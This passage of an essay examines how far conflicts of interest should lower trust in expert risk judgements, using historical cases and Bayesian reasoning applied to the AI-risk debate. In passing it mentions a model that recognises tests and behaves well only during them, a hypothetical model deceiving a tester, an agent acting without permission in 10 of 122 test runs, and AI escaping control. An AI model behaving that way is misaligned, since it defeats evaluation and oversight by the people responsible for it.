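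Neil Ferguson, the adviser with declared interests, said in Scrip's *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* that the emergency committee never gave advice on antivirals or vaccines. According to WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*, he earned less than $7,000 from drug companies in 2007 and nothing from them afterwards. This is a fair defence of the 2009 committee, but not of the 2004 guidance, which was about drugs and vaccines.

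The panel's main finding also does not rule out self-persuasion. The panel interviewed people and read documents, which is a good way to discover bribes or pressure, but self-persuasion leaves no such evidence. An expert who had come to think highly of Tamiflu after years of paid lectures would have sincerely said that nobody had influenced him.

Some evidence suggests that WHO was slow to accept good news. Gerd Gigerenzer, an expert on communicating risk, told Cohen and Carter that WHO kept its estimate of 2 billion likely cases even after only one or two people in a thousand caught the virus during the winter in Australia and New Zealand. Either money from drug companies or excessive caution would explain that.

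Critics doubted the panel's independence too. Of its 29 members, 13 belonged to the pool of experts from which WHO had drawn the emergency committee. One, John Mackenzie, had chaired that committee, though he resigned from the panel before it finished. Comparing the advice of committee members with and without industry ties would have been more informative, but WHO didn't publish what each member had said.

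### Biologists who restricted their own research

The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in some rodents, into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment in 1971 because colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape. Three years later he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks.

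About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions where the likely danger was greater, and to hold off on the riskiest experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years, as scientists did more of the work and nobody was known to have fallen ill from it.

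By pausing, the biologists risked losing discoveries to scientists who didn't. But they also had incentives to be cautious. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be liable if someone fell ill, and many feared that politicians would impose harsher rules if the biologists did nothing. They also chose restrictions they could tolerate.

Most of them had no money at stake either. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 appeal, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and within a few years gene splicing had become an industry. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists should agree on rules while most of them still work for public institutions, because it will be too late once company scientists dominate the field. By that standard, it has been too late for AI researchers for some time, because company scientists already dominate their field.

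Asilomar is good evidence that experts can act against their immediate interests, but the biologists seem to have overestimated the risk. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the appeal and later regretted it.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs considered a much larger danger in secret. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release more heat, which would cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the discussions, took this seriously enough to cross the country to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe checked Teller's assumptions, found some of them wrong and concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite.

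A fusion fire in air goes out if the hot air always loses more energy as radiation than fusion adds. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the losses were larger at every temperature, even if they greatly exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts. At the most extreme temperatures the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb of the time could have heated enough air to anywhere near those temperatures.

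This story doesn't show that the physicists put conscience above interest, although people sometimes tell it that way. Oppenheimer's journey does suggest that he was willing to hear bad news. But the physicists wanted a bomb before Germany had one, and their answer allowed them to continue. It was also correct, so we can't tell from it whether they would have accepted an unwelcome one. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had been any such chance.

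The calculation was also a less reliable guide than its success suggests. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. A similar oversight in 1942 could have gone unnoticed, since almost nobody outside the project knew there was a question to check.

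### What the cases have in common with AI

| Who judged the risk | Convenient belief | Likeliest effect of the incentive | What could have corrected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle managers | Small danger | Self-persuasion, strategic statement or both | Their own engineers, and damage on earlier flights |
| Reviewers with tobacco ties | Small danger | Selection and amplification | Reviews by authors without ties |
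| Exxon's executives | Small danger | Strategic statement | Their own scientists, and later the temperature record |
| Securitisation staff | Small danger | Self-persuasion or selection | House prices, but only after years of rises |
| WHO's advisers | Large danger | Unclear | Death rates within months, and an inquiry afterwards |
| Biologists at Asilomar | Small danger | Little | Years of experiments without known harm |
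| Bomb physicists | Small danger | None visible | Calculation by colleagues |

Frequent feedback didn't protect people from misjudging risk when the feedback was misleading. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle before the Challenger disaster. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was still a 79% chance of such a run. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers claimed, such a run was almost certain. The 24 successes should therefore have raised the odds of the managers' figure, relative to 1 in 100, by a factor of only about 1.3, yet officials treated them as strong evidence of safety. Similarly, the absence of an AI catastrophe so far is evidence against predictions that one would have happened by now, but it gives little reason to prefer a risk estimate of 1% over the next decade to one of 10%.

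The eroded seals were better evidence, because they showed that the rockets weren't working as designed. AI developers get comparable warnings when a model does something they didn't intend in a test, and like NASA's managers they can count the test as a success because nothing worse happened. People find and fix minor faults in every technology, and most never lead to disaster, but Feynman objected that NASA kept flying without understanding why the seals eroded.

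Experts did best where they could measure or calculate what they were arguing about, and where others repeated the work. Exxon's scientists and the bomb physicists had equations that a colleague with different interests could check, but nobody has an equation for whether an AI system will escape human control. Narrower questions, such as whether a model can break into a particular network, can be tested as the shuttle's software was, by a separate team trying to prove the developer wrong. Incentives should therefore distort the answers to those questions less than they distort estimates of p(doom).

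All seven cases are famous, however, and most are famous because something went wrong. Suppose 1,000 groups of experts each have a stake in a risk they assess, and 50 of them badly underestimate it. Investigators will write long reports about many of those 50 and almost nothing about the other 950. A reader could learn a lot from the reports about how biased judgment works, but not how common it is.

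The choice of which past cases became famous may also favour one side in the dispute over AI. When experts wrongly say that something is safe, a disaster may follow, and a commission then examines their papers. Exaggerating a danger mostly wastes money, and if people act on the warning, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether it was exaggerated. That could be why examples of incentives to reassure are easier to find than examples of incentives to alarm. WHO's advisers attracted scrutiny because the pandemic was mild, and few people would have cared who paid for Hayden's lectures if it had killed tens of millions.

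The studies of passive smoking and of mortgage traders are less exposed to this problem, because they counted every review they could find or sampled people from a conference list. But Cheng and colleagues still chose their subject after the crash had made it notorious. To learn how often a stake misleads experts, someone would have to list old risk assessments before checking which were right, and then compare the errors of experts with and without a stake.

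## How far a conflict of interest should lower trust in expert testimony

Investigators could judge NASA's managers and Exxon's scientists by what happened later. Someone who hears a warning about AI has to decide how much to believe it before anyone knows the outcome, and usually can't check the technical argument. The listener can still ask whether the expert would probably give the same warning if it were false. If so, the warning is weak evidence.

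### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. All five help the novice judge the experts instead of the issue itself. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, which criticises this project, accepts that novices have little hope of settling the issue themselves.

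Most of Goldman's list is of limited use for AI. A novice watching a debate can notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, but a well-coached speaker can look better informed than he is. Credentials don't separate Hinton and Bengio from LeCun, since the three shared the Turing Award. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become easy for anyone to check later. In 2001, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can't be checked yet, and neither camp has done clearly better on the shorter-term forecasts that can.

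Experts' interests are relatively easy to find out about, which may be why people argue about them so much. Goldman holds that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the other more. He adds that both experts often have compromising interests. Nearly everyone in the AI dispute has such interests, so a listener needs to know how much to discount each person's testimony.

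### How much a warning should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the discount:

P(danger | warning) / P(no danger | warning) = P(danger) / P(no danger) × P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger)

The listener multiplies the odds that the danger is real by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the expert is to warn if the danger is real than if it isn't.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert with no stake would warn with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.3 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a warning raises the odds to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. An expert who gains by warning would do so with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it isn't, a ratio of only about 1.2. The table adds an expert who loses by warning and one whose contract almost completely prevents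 them from speaking.

| Expert | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Listener's estimate after a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| Gains by warning | 0.95 | 0.8 | 12% | 2.7% |
| Loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% | 5.5% |
| Almost unable to speak | 0.1 | 0.01 | 53% | 9.2% |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real expert.

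A warning from an expert who profits by it still slightly raises the estimated probability of the danger. It would lower that estimate only if the expert were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. People who say "he would say that, wouldn't he?" sometimes conclude that the danger is small, which doesn't follow.

Silence from someone with a strong reason to keep quiet is weak evidence that there is no danger. The expert in the last row would stay silent 90% of the time even if the danger were real, so the listener's estimate barely moves from 10%. Some lab employees have had similar reasons to keep quiet. In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns" to anyone but the companies, according to Insurance Business' *Experts warn of 'human extinction'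 if risks of AI ignored*. Silence is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who would have gained by warning.

The likelihood ratio depends on the expert's competence as well as honesty. An honest expert who can't tell a dangerous AI system from a harmless one would warn equally often in both cases, so the ratio would be 1. So Marcus can accept that Coxon is sincere and still reject his conclusion.

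### Statements against interest

American courts treat a statement as more trustworthy when it harms the person who made it. Courts usually refuse to hear second-hand testimony, but *Rules of Evidence Rule 804* makes an exception when the original speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to them, financially or legally, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The advisory committee's notes justify this exception on the assumption that people don't say such things "unless satisfied for good reason that they are true".

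Coxon's warning looks like a statement of this kind. He left before his shares vested and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But the rule works best for facts that the speaker knows first-hand, and a man who admits to a debt usually knows whether he owes the money. A researcher who gives up a fortune to warn of extinction has shown that he believes the warning, but he can't know the future in the same way.

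The committee also warned that a damaging statement may harm the speaker less than it seems to. The Third Circuit (1981), a US federal appeals court, quoted the committee's example of a suspect in custody who confesses and implicates someone else, possibly to please the authorities. A lab leader who tells a government that AI is dangerous and that rival labs are careless is in a somewhat similar position, since the admission may win goodwill and the accusation may hurt a competitor.

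People who lose money by making a statement can still gain something else from it, as Coxon did when he lost his shares but gained a very large audience. The older common law recognised only financial and property interests, but the committee noted that even within that limit courts showed "striking ingenuity in discovering an against-interest aspect". Commentators on AI have been just as inventive in finding ways that a statement serves or harms the speaker's interests.

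### When nobody agrees what the interest is

The clearest example is Hubinger's post, which people took for either a blunder or marketing, as Axios reported. Suppose a listener starts at 10% and uses the numbers in the table. Hubinger's warning raises the estimate to 12% if the listener believes warnings help Anthropic and its staff, and to 53% if the listener believes warnings hurt them. The listener has learned the same thing about AI in both cases, so the estimates differ only because of a theory about what is good for Anthropic.

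A listener who thinks the two theories equally likely should average the probabilities of a warning under each theory before comparing them. The chance of a warning is then 0.725 if the danger is real and 0.425 if it isn't, which puts the chance of danger at 16%. That is much closer to 12% than to 53%, because most false alarms would come from experts who profit by warning. On these numbers, the listener would have to be about 80% sure that the warning went against the expert's interests to give it as much weight as one from an expert with no stake.

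There is some evidence for each theory. Jensen Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry had products to launch. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). On the other side, The Next Web reported that Coxon's resignation led to at least one public call to pause Anthropic's share sale until someone had investigated his claims. When Hubinger posted, he couldn't have known how such calls would affect the sale. His own interests may also have differed from the company's, since a safety researcher has a reputation among colleagues to consider as well as any shares.

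The same calculation applies to reassurance. TechSpot quotes Huang as calling the intentions of chief executives who ask for AI regulation "deeply conflicted". As a chipmaker's chief executive, he is conflicted too. If he would reassure people with probability 0.95 when there is no danger and 0.8 when there is, his reassurance should lower a 10% estimate of the chance of danger only to 8.6%.

Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang is "talking his own book" but is also a genuine techno-optimist. That is a fair defence of Huang's honesty, but it doesn't make his reassurance more informative, because a sincere optimist who would be cheerful however great the danger was tells listeners as little about it as a salesman does.

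### Ten experts with one interest

Agreement between experts is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. If ten experts without a stake reached their views independently, and each warning had a likelihood ratio of 3, their warnings would raise an estimate from 10% to more than 99.9%. Warnings from ten experts who gain by warning would raise it to 38% if they also reached their views independently. But if the same incentive moves all ten, so that either all of them warn or none does, their warnings count as one and the estimate rises only to 12%.

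Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. A follower who copies 40% of the guru's beliefs, true and false ones equally often, therefore adds no evidence either. Experts can meet this condition by doing their own experiments, or by looking for flaws in the first expert's reasoning and finding none.

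Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had said. Their support adds most to Coxon's claim that people building AI sincerely fear it. Each of the three could observe that fear in different colleagues and conversations, so their accounts are closer to those of three independent witnesses. Their views on whether AI could kill everyone are much less independent, because they share an employer, many of the same test results and probably much of the same reading.

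In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. One reason to doubt the principle is that people choose whom to follow. If ten capable engineers separately decided that Hubinger's judgment deserved their trust, their agreement would be some evidence of his reliability. It would be weaker evidence if they followed him because he was their manager.

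For numerical estimates, such as p(doom), statisticians can work out roughly how many independent experts a group is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the limits tend to be "remarkably low". In the simplest case, n equally accurate experts whose errors all have correlation ρ with one another are worth this many independent ones:

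n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, ten experts are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total to 2. Even estimates from 1,171 people, the number of lab employees who first signed the July statement, would be worth slightly less than two independent estimates. Nobody knows the real correlation between lab employees' errors, but the employees have enough in common that it is unlikely to be near zero.

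When a listener doesn't know how sources are correlated, the safest choice can be to listen to just one. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) proved this in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* for decisions with two possible situations and two actions, such as a government choosing whether to stop or allow a project that may or may not be dangerous. Their strategy guards against the worst possible correlation, so it is more cautious than most listeners need to be. Someone who knows that two experts have different employers, methods and interests can reasonably use both.

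Sceptics can share an interest as well. Chipmakers, investors and start-up founders all profit from fast growth, so their views that AI is safe are not independent of one another. Goldman worries most about bias that affects a whole field, because the colleagues a novice would consult have it too. He suggests that researchers competing for funds may exaggerate how much their evidence proves, and that outsiders will find this hard to detect. Agreement about a risk between a chip executive and a safety campaigner would probably be stronger evidence than agreement among ten of either.

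### How large the effect is in drug trials

Medicine has the best evidence on how much a sponsor's interest changes what experts report. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Later reviews found a smaller gap. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual checks on a study's methods didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies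 were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment).

If a stake made AI experts a third more likely to give false warnings, the chance of a false warning would rise from 0.3 to 0.4. A warning would then raise an estimate from 10% to 20%, compared with 25% if the expert had no stake. This discount is modest, and much smaller than in the example of the expert who gains by warning. The comparison is rough, because the Cochrane figures cover all favourable conclusions and don't separate true ones from false.

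A conflict of interest should probably lower trust more in forecasts of AI catastrophe than in drug trials. A drug trial has a control group and a planned outcome to measure, while a forecaster has neither and so has more freedom in reaching a conclusion. Authors also had more freedom in the reviews of passive smoking, and those with tobacco industry ties were about seven times as likely as the others to conclude that it was not harmful, although selection could explain much of that gap.

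*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined trials that compared cholesterol-lowering statins with rival drugs, and found that the odds of a conclusion favouring the tested drug were about 35 times higher when its maker had paid for the trial. The number of trials was small enough that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 168.

A company may also test a good drug against a weak rival, which would produce favourable results without any misreporting. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) dealt with this by comparing trials of exactly the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when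 its maker sponsored the trial.

A financial interest doesn't always bias results in the expected direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in animal studies that companies had not paid for. One possible reason is that a company uses animal studies to decide whether to spend millions on human trials, so an exaggerated result would cost it money. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others. An AI lab may similarly want accurate private tests of its models and still prefer a flattering public summary.

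### How true facts can mislead

Most of the gap that Oostrom measured arose because trials in which the maker's drug did well were more likely to be published. The patients, doses and lengths of the trials were similar whoever paid for them, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. A doctor who read only honest, well-run trials could therefore still overrate a drug.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses a coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time to illustrate the problem. At first, heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. A listener's conclusion should depend on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

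| How the speaker chose | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked the three flips before seeing any results | 89% |
| Reports three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head | 6% |

In the last case, the other seven flips must have been tails. The speaker says the same true sentence each time, but it can be good or weak evidence for heads, or strong evidence against heads.

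When a campaigner describes three tests in which an AI deceived someone, or a company describes three in which it behaved well, readers need to know how many tests there were and why they are hearing about these three. The AI Security Institute's account of its July test is more useful than either because the Institute reported that an agent acted without permission in 10 of the 122 runs.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky warns against using suspicion of filtering as an excuse to dismiss every unwelcome argument chosen by an interested person. Someone who already knows the best evidence for their own side has no reason to imagine that the opponent is hiding more of it, so an unwelcome fact still counts as evidence. Filtered evidence is most dangerous for a newcomer who has heard only one side.

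Hearing both sides helps, since each has a motive to bring up what the other leaves out. Courts rely on this, and Yudkowsky thinks it works almost as well as one curious investigator when there are only two possible answers. It works less well for AI, where the danger could vary in both form and size. Both sides also have little reason to mention facts that help neither, such as the weak relationship between worry about AI and accuracy in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

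## When the origin of a belief counts against it

A listener who can't check an expert's argument has to judge the expert. In the dispute over AI risk, people also bring up motives when they could check the argument themselves, as if explaining why someone believes in or doubts the danger settled whether they are right. Philosophers disagree about when the history of a belief is a reason to give it up.

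### The case for ignoring motives

The writer C. S. Lewis named this habit Bulverism in an essay that Lewisiana, a website of notes on his work, dates to 1941. The name comes from an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father say, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Ezekiel decides that nobody needs to refute an argument. His method, as quoted in Worldview Bulletin, is "Assume that your opponent is wrong, and then explain his error".

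In a passage quoted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis describes a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance, which he may well have been hoping for. Lewis says the only way to find out whether the man has the money is to work through the sum. The man's hopes matter only if the sum is wrong, in which case they may help to explain the mistake.

Bulverism is close to the genetic fallacy, which is to infer that a belief is true or false from how someone came to hold it. Examples of the fallacy include "Labs profit from fear, so AI isn't dangerous" and "Chipmakers profit from calm, so AI is dangerous."

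Andrew Ng says in a letter in The Batch that he prefers to argue about what a policy would do, such as whether it would stifle open-source software, and rarely argues about the people who support it. But in the same letter he lists the incentives for spreading fear. He begins by calling takeover scenarios closer to science fiction than to science, then explains why people believe in them without first arguing that the belief is wrong. He had written about exaggerated fears a year earlier and may have thought he had already made that case. He also finds motives useful for predicting what people will do, which is different from deciding whether they are right.

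Motive stories are also very easy to vary. The fact that safety researchers would lose their jobs if the danger were small could explain why they think it is large, but the fact that developers would lose their profits if the danger were large explains the opposite belief just as well. The story about safety researchers would also work equally well for people who study nuclear war or climate change. This flexibility is a good objection to a motive story with no other support, but a weaker one when separate evidence shows that the motive had an effect, as when debaters who were randomly assigned to sides came to believe different facts.

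### The argument from origins

The origin of a belief is sometimes a good reason to doubt it, although Lewis's advice suits sums, which anyone can redo. Someone who is sure that Portland is the capital of Maine, and then learns that a hypnotist planted the idea, should become less sure. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) uses this example to argue that evidence about how a belief arose is still evidence, even if it has nothing to do with the belief's subject.

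Lewis distinguished ordinary causes of belief from a special kind he called reasons. In a passage quoted in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), he complained that Bulverists claim to have reasons themselves and allow their opponents only causes. But the same fact can both cause a belief and support it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Similarly, if a lab employee became alarmed after watching an unreleased model deceive a tester, her job caused her belief by giving her access to evidence.

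A genealogical argument has to find a cause that doesn't support the belief. It runs like this:

1. Some factor, such as a salary, led a person to a belief.
2. The factor would have led them to the same belief even if it were false.
3. The person has no other good reason for the belief.
4. Nobody should be confident of a belief that they hold only because of such a factor.
5. So the person should not be confident of it.

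The argument does not commit the genetic fallacy, because its conclusion leaves open whether the belief is true. Most accusations in the AI dispute offer some support for the first premise and none for the others. The first premise is false in cases of selection, because a researcher who was already afraid before she took the job did not get her fear from her salary. The third premise is the hardest to establish about someone else. A critic would have to show that the researcher's other reasons are bad, a step Bulver skips.

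### Whether the argument proves too much

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between analytic truths (true by definition, such as "bachelors are unmarried") and synthetic ones. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that he might have held the opposite view if he had gone to Harvard.

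If the influence of upbringing and chance is a reason to give up a belief, few beliefs seem safe, because both have influenced almost everything people think. According to Vavova, White suspects that the real problem is disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be bothered that clever people at Harvard disagree with him, and how he came to his own opinion adds nothing. Vavova replies that the problem can exist without disagreement. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, nobody would disagree, but everyone would still have a reason to doubt it. A field in which one funder had shaped every researcher's opinion would be a milder example.

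White also warns that if people could keep a belief only when they had independent proof that they were reliable, they would have to give up nearly everything they believe, since nobody can check their own mind without using it. Vavova therefore proposes a weaker rule, under which people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, but needn't do so just because they can't prove they are reliable. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it.

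Vavova's main example is an experiment in which a participant watches a video, reads some data and leaves convinced that pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The experimenters then tell her that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data compelling. She can't reasonably use her belief that pets help as evidence that she was in the half that saw no cues.

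Some invented numbers show how far she should revise her belief. Suppose she started at 50%. The data would convince half of the people who saw no cues, and such people are right 90% of the time when convinced. The cues convince everyone who sees them, whatever the truth is. Since a person who saw the cues was twice as likely to be convinced, the chance that she saw them is now two thirds. Her confidence should be:

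1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 50% = 63%

She should be much less confident than 90%, but she needn't go all the way back to 50%, because she may have read the data properly.

Vavova thinks Cohen probably has to revise his belief too, because he considered the two universities equally good at training philosophers. He could worry less if he learned that Harvard's leading philosopher was so charismatic that students believed whatever he said, while Oxford's was dull.

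An AI researcher would be in much the same position if she had equally good offers from a frontier lab and a university, chose the lab for the weather, and later found that most people at the university had reached the opposite conclusion about how dangerous AI is. She might point out that lab staff see models that professors don't, which is true whether or not the models are dangerous. But a professor could point to an advantage that is also independent of that question, such as having no product to ship, and it isn't obvious which advantage matters more.

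Vavova accepts that her rule doesn't settle how much to revise a belief in a particular case. The rule also favours incurious people, since someone who never looks for evidence of their own errors will rarely find a reason to change their mind.

Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, doubts that the best way to criticize an idea through its origins is to argue that people aren't justified in believing it. She is more interested in the idea's effects, including whose power it helps to entrench. Lennard's complaint that talk of extinction is convenient for AI executives is partly about such effects. Lennard could be right about who benefits without giving anyone a reason to lower their p(doom).

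### Why opponents look biased

In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that it is often rational to conclude that an opponent is biased without knowing anything about their motives. He treats bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard, so even a bathroom scale can be biased if it always reads two kilos too heavy.

Suppose a sceptic notices that a colleague rates every new model as more dangerous than the sceptic does. If the sceptic's ratings are right, the colleague's errors all go in the same direction, so the colleague is biased. The colleague can use the same reasoning to conclude that the sceptic is biased. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) describes two equally informed and rational people with opposing political views, and says each is "bound to think that the other one is biased".

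If Kelly is right, the impression that the other camp is biased adds almost nothing to the fact that the two camps disagree. Discounting the other camp's opinions because of that impression would be circular, since the impression came from assuming that they were wrong. The impression also isn't evidence of a motive. A faulty scale is consistently wrong without having one, but when people seem consistently wrong, it is easy to assume that self-interest is the reason.

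*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines four ways to justify the charge that an opponent is biased. The table applies them to AI.

| Reasoning | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| I am right, so they must be biased | "The danger is obvious, so informed people who doubt it are in denial" | Anyone could dismiss any critic this way, however expert |
| The evidence is overwhelming, and they still reject it | "They're like people who think the Earth is flat" | Hardly any forecast about AI has evidence that strong |
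| Something that usually biases people applies to them | "She owns shares in the lab" | Something else may offset it, and the accuser may have a similar stake |
| One of us must be biased, and I am not | "I have looked at this objectively" | People are poor judges of their own bias |

A specific influence on someone, such as owning shares, can be a reason to discount their opinion. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a woman at a school music contest thinks that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside her thinks the opposite, and then she learns that he is Aksel's father. She can discount his opinion without relying on her own view of the performances, as Christensen requires. But Ballantyne adds that if the father is also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism, she can no longer assume that he is biased. Likewise, people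 who point to a lab employee's shares should check for anything that offsets their influence, such as an equally good job offer elsewhere.

They should also check themselves, which is harder. Psychologists use the term "bias blind spot" for the tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself. People judge others by their behavior but judge themselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal bias. In experiments that Ballantyne describes, the difference remained even after people had read or heard what others reported thinking and accepted those reports as accurate.

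In another study of American and Canadian students, opponents of the invasion of Iraq saw more self-interest in the US president's motives than supporters did. Some may have opposed the war because they already distrusted him, so the study doesn't show that disagreement caused the suspicion. But people arguing about AI often suspect their opponents of self-interest in the same way. A campaigner may ask what a chip executive gains from his opinion and what he would lose by changing it, but she would often have to admit to similar incentives herself.

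The research on the blind spot is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable someone's judgment is rather than about the question itself. Christensen has written about how such evidence should affect belief, and Ballantyne illustrates it with a pilot flying above 10,000 feet. The pilot calculates how much fuel she has left, then remembers that thin air can impair people's reasoning without their noticing. Even if her calculation is correct, she should trust it less until an oxygen detector shows that she is fine.

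Checking the sums again herself wouldn't help much, because anything that impaired her judgment the first time could impair it again. About a century ago, the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues tested the effects of thin air in a steel chamber. Onlookers saw two of the scientists turn blue and shake, so they let some air back in. An indignant note from inside the chamber reads "some bastard has turned tap".

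Some philosophers don't think such evidence should change anyone's mind. Ronald Dworkin held that people with good reasons for a belief can count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova objects that this view would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of their own errors.

Nobody has an instrument that detects bias in beliefs about AI. Ballantyne concludes that people should hold many of their controversial beliefs less confidently. That means a lower estimate for a campaigner whose p(doom) is 90% and a higher one for a sceptic whose p(doom) is 0.1%.

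### Three arguments about AI

A speaker's motive matters less the more of the argument readers can check for themselves. For example, one argument is that passing a safety test is not enough to show that a model is safe, because a model could recognise the test and behave well only during it. A reader can check this reasoning in a minute, and it is equally sound when it comes from a campaigner with a grant to protect. The same is true of a sceptic's argument that bad behaviour in an artificial test is not enough to show that a model would behave badly in ordinary use.

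The origin of the belief doesn't matter in either argument, just as it doesn't matter with Lewis's bank balance. It does matter when the speaker adds a claim that the reader can't check, such as that a particular unreleased model does recognise its tests. The speaker also chose which sound argument to mention, so the reader still needs to ask what the speaker left out.

LeCun's judgment that today's AI doesn't understand the physical world well enough is harder to assess. He gives reasons, but part of his confidence presumably comes from an intuition about such systems that he has built up over decades and can't fully put into words. His experience is a reason to trust his judgment, though his company's stake in it is a separate reason for some doubt.

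An expert's motives also matter more when the expert has had no chance to learn from mistakes. An expert with an intuition about what a language model can't do will find out within a year or two whether that intuition is reliable. Nobody has had such feedback about whether people can keep control of a superintelligence, so motives deserve more weight on that question. This applies equally to the motives of a safety researcher who says, after years of working with language models, that they will probably escape control.

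Suppose a lab employee puts p(doom) at 10% and a chip executive puts it at 1%, and neither explains why. Readers can't check their reasoning, so they have little to go on except evidence about what shaped each person's judgment. Even with that evidence, it is hard to know how much to correct. If the employee's job raised her estimate and the executive's lowered his only about as much as being randomly assigned a side moved the debaters, correcting for this would give about 9% and 1.1%. If her job had instead multiplied her odds by ten and his had divided his by ten, the correction would nearly reverse the estimates, to about 1% for her and 9% for him.

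The employee could help by showing her steps. Perhaps she sees a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that it then has goals its makers didn't intend, and a 50% chance that it then takes control. A reader can confirm that these multiply to 10%, and can argue with any one of them. Her motives then matter only for the three estimates, but they may matter a good deal there, because she could have adjusted the estimates until they gave the answer she started with.

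### What to do about one's own suspected bias

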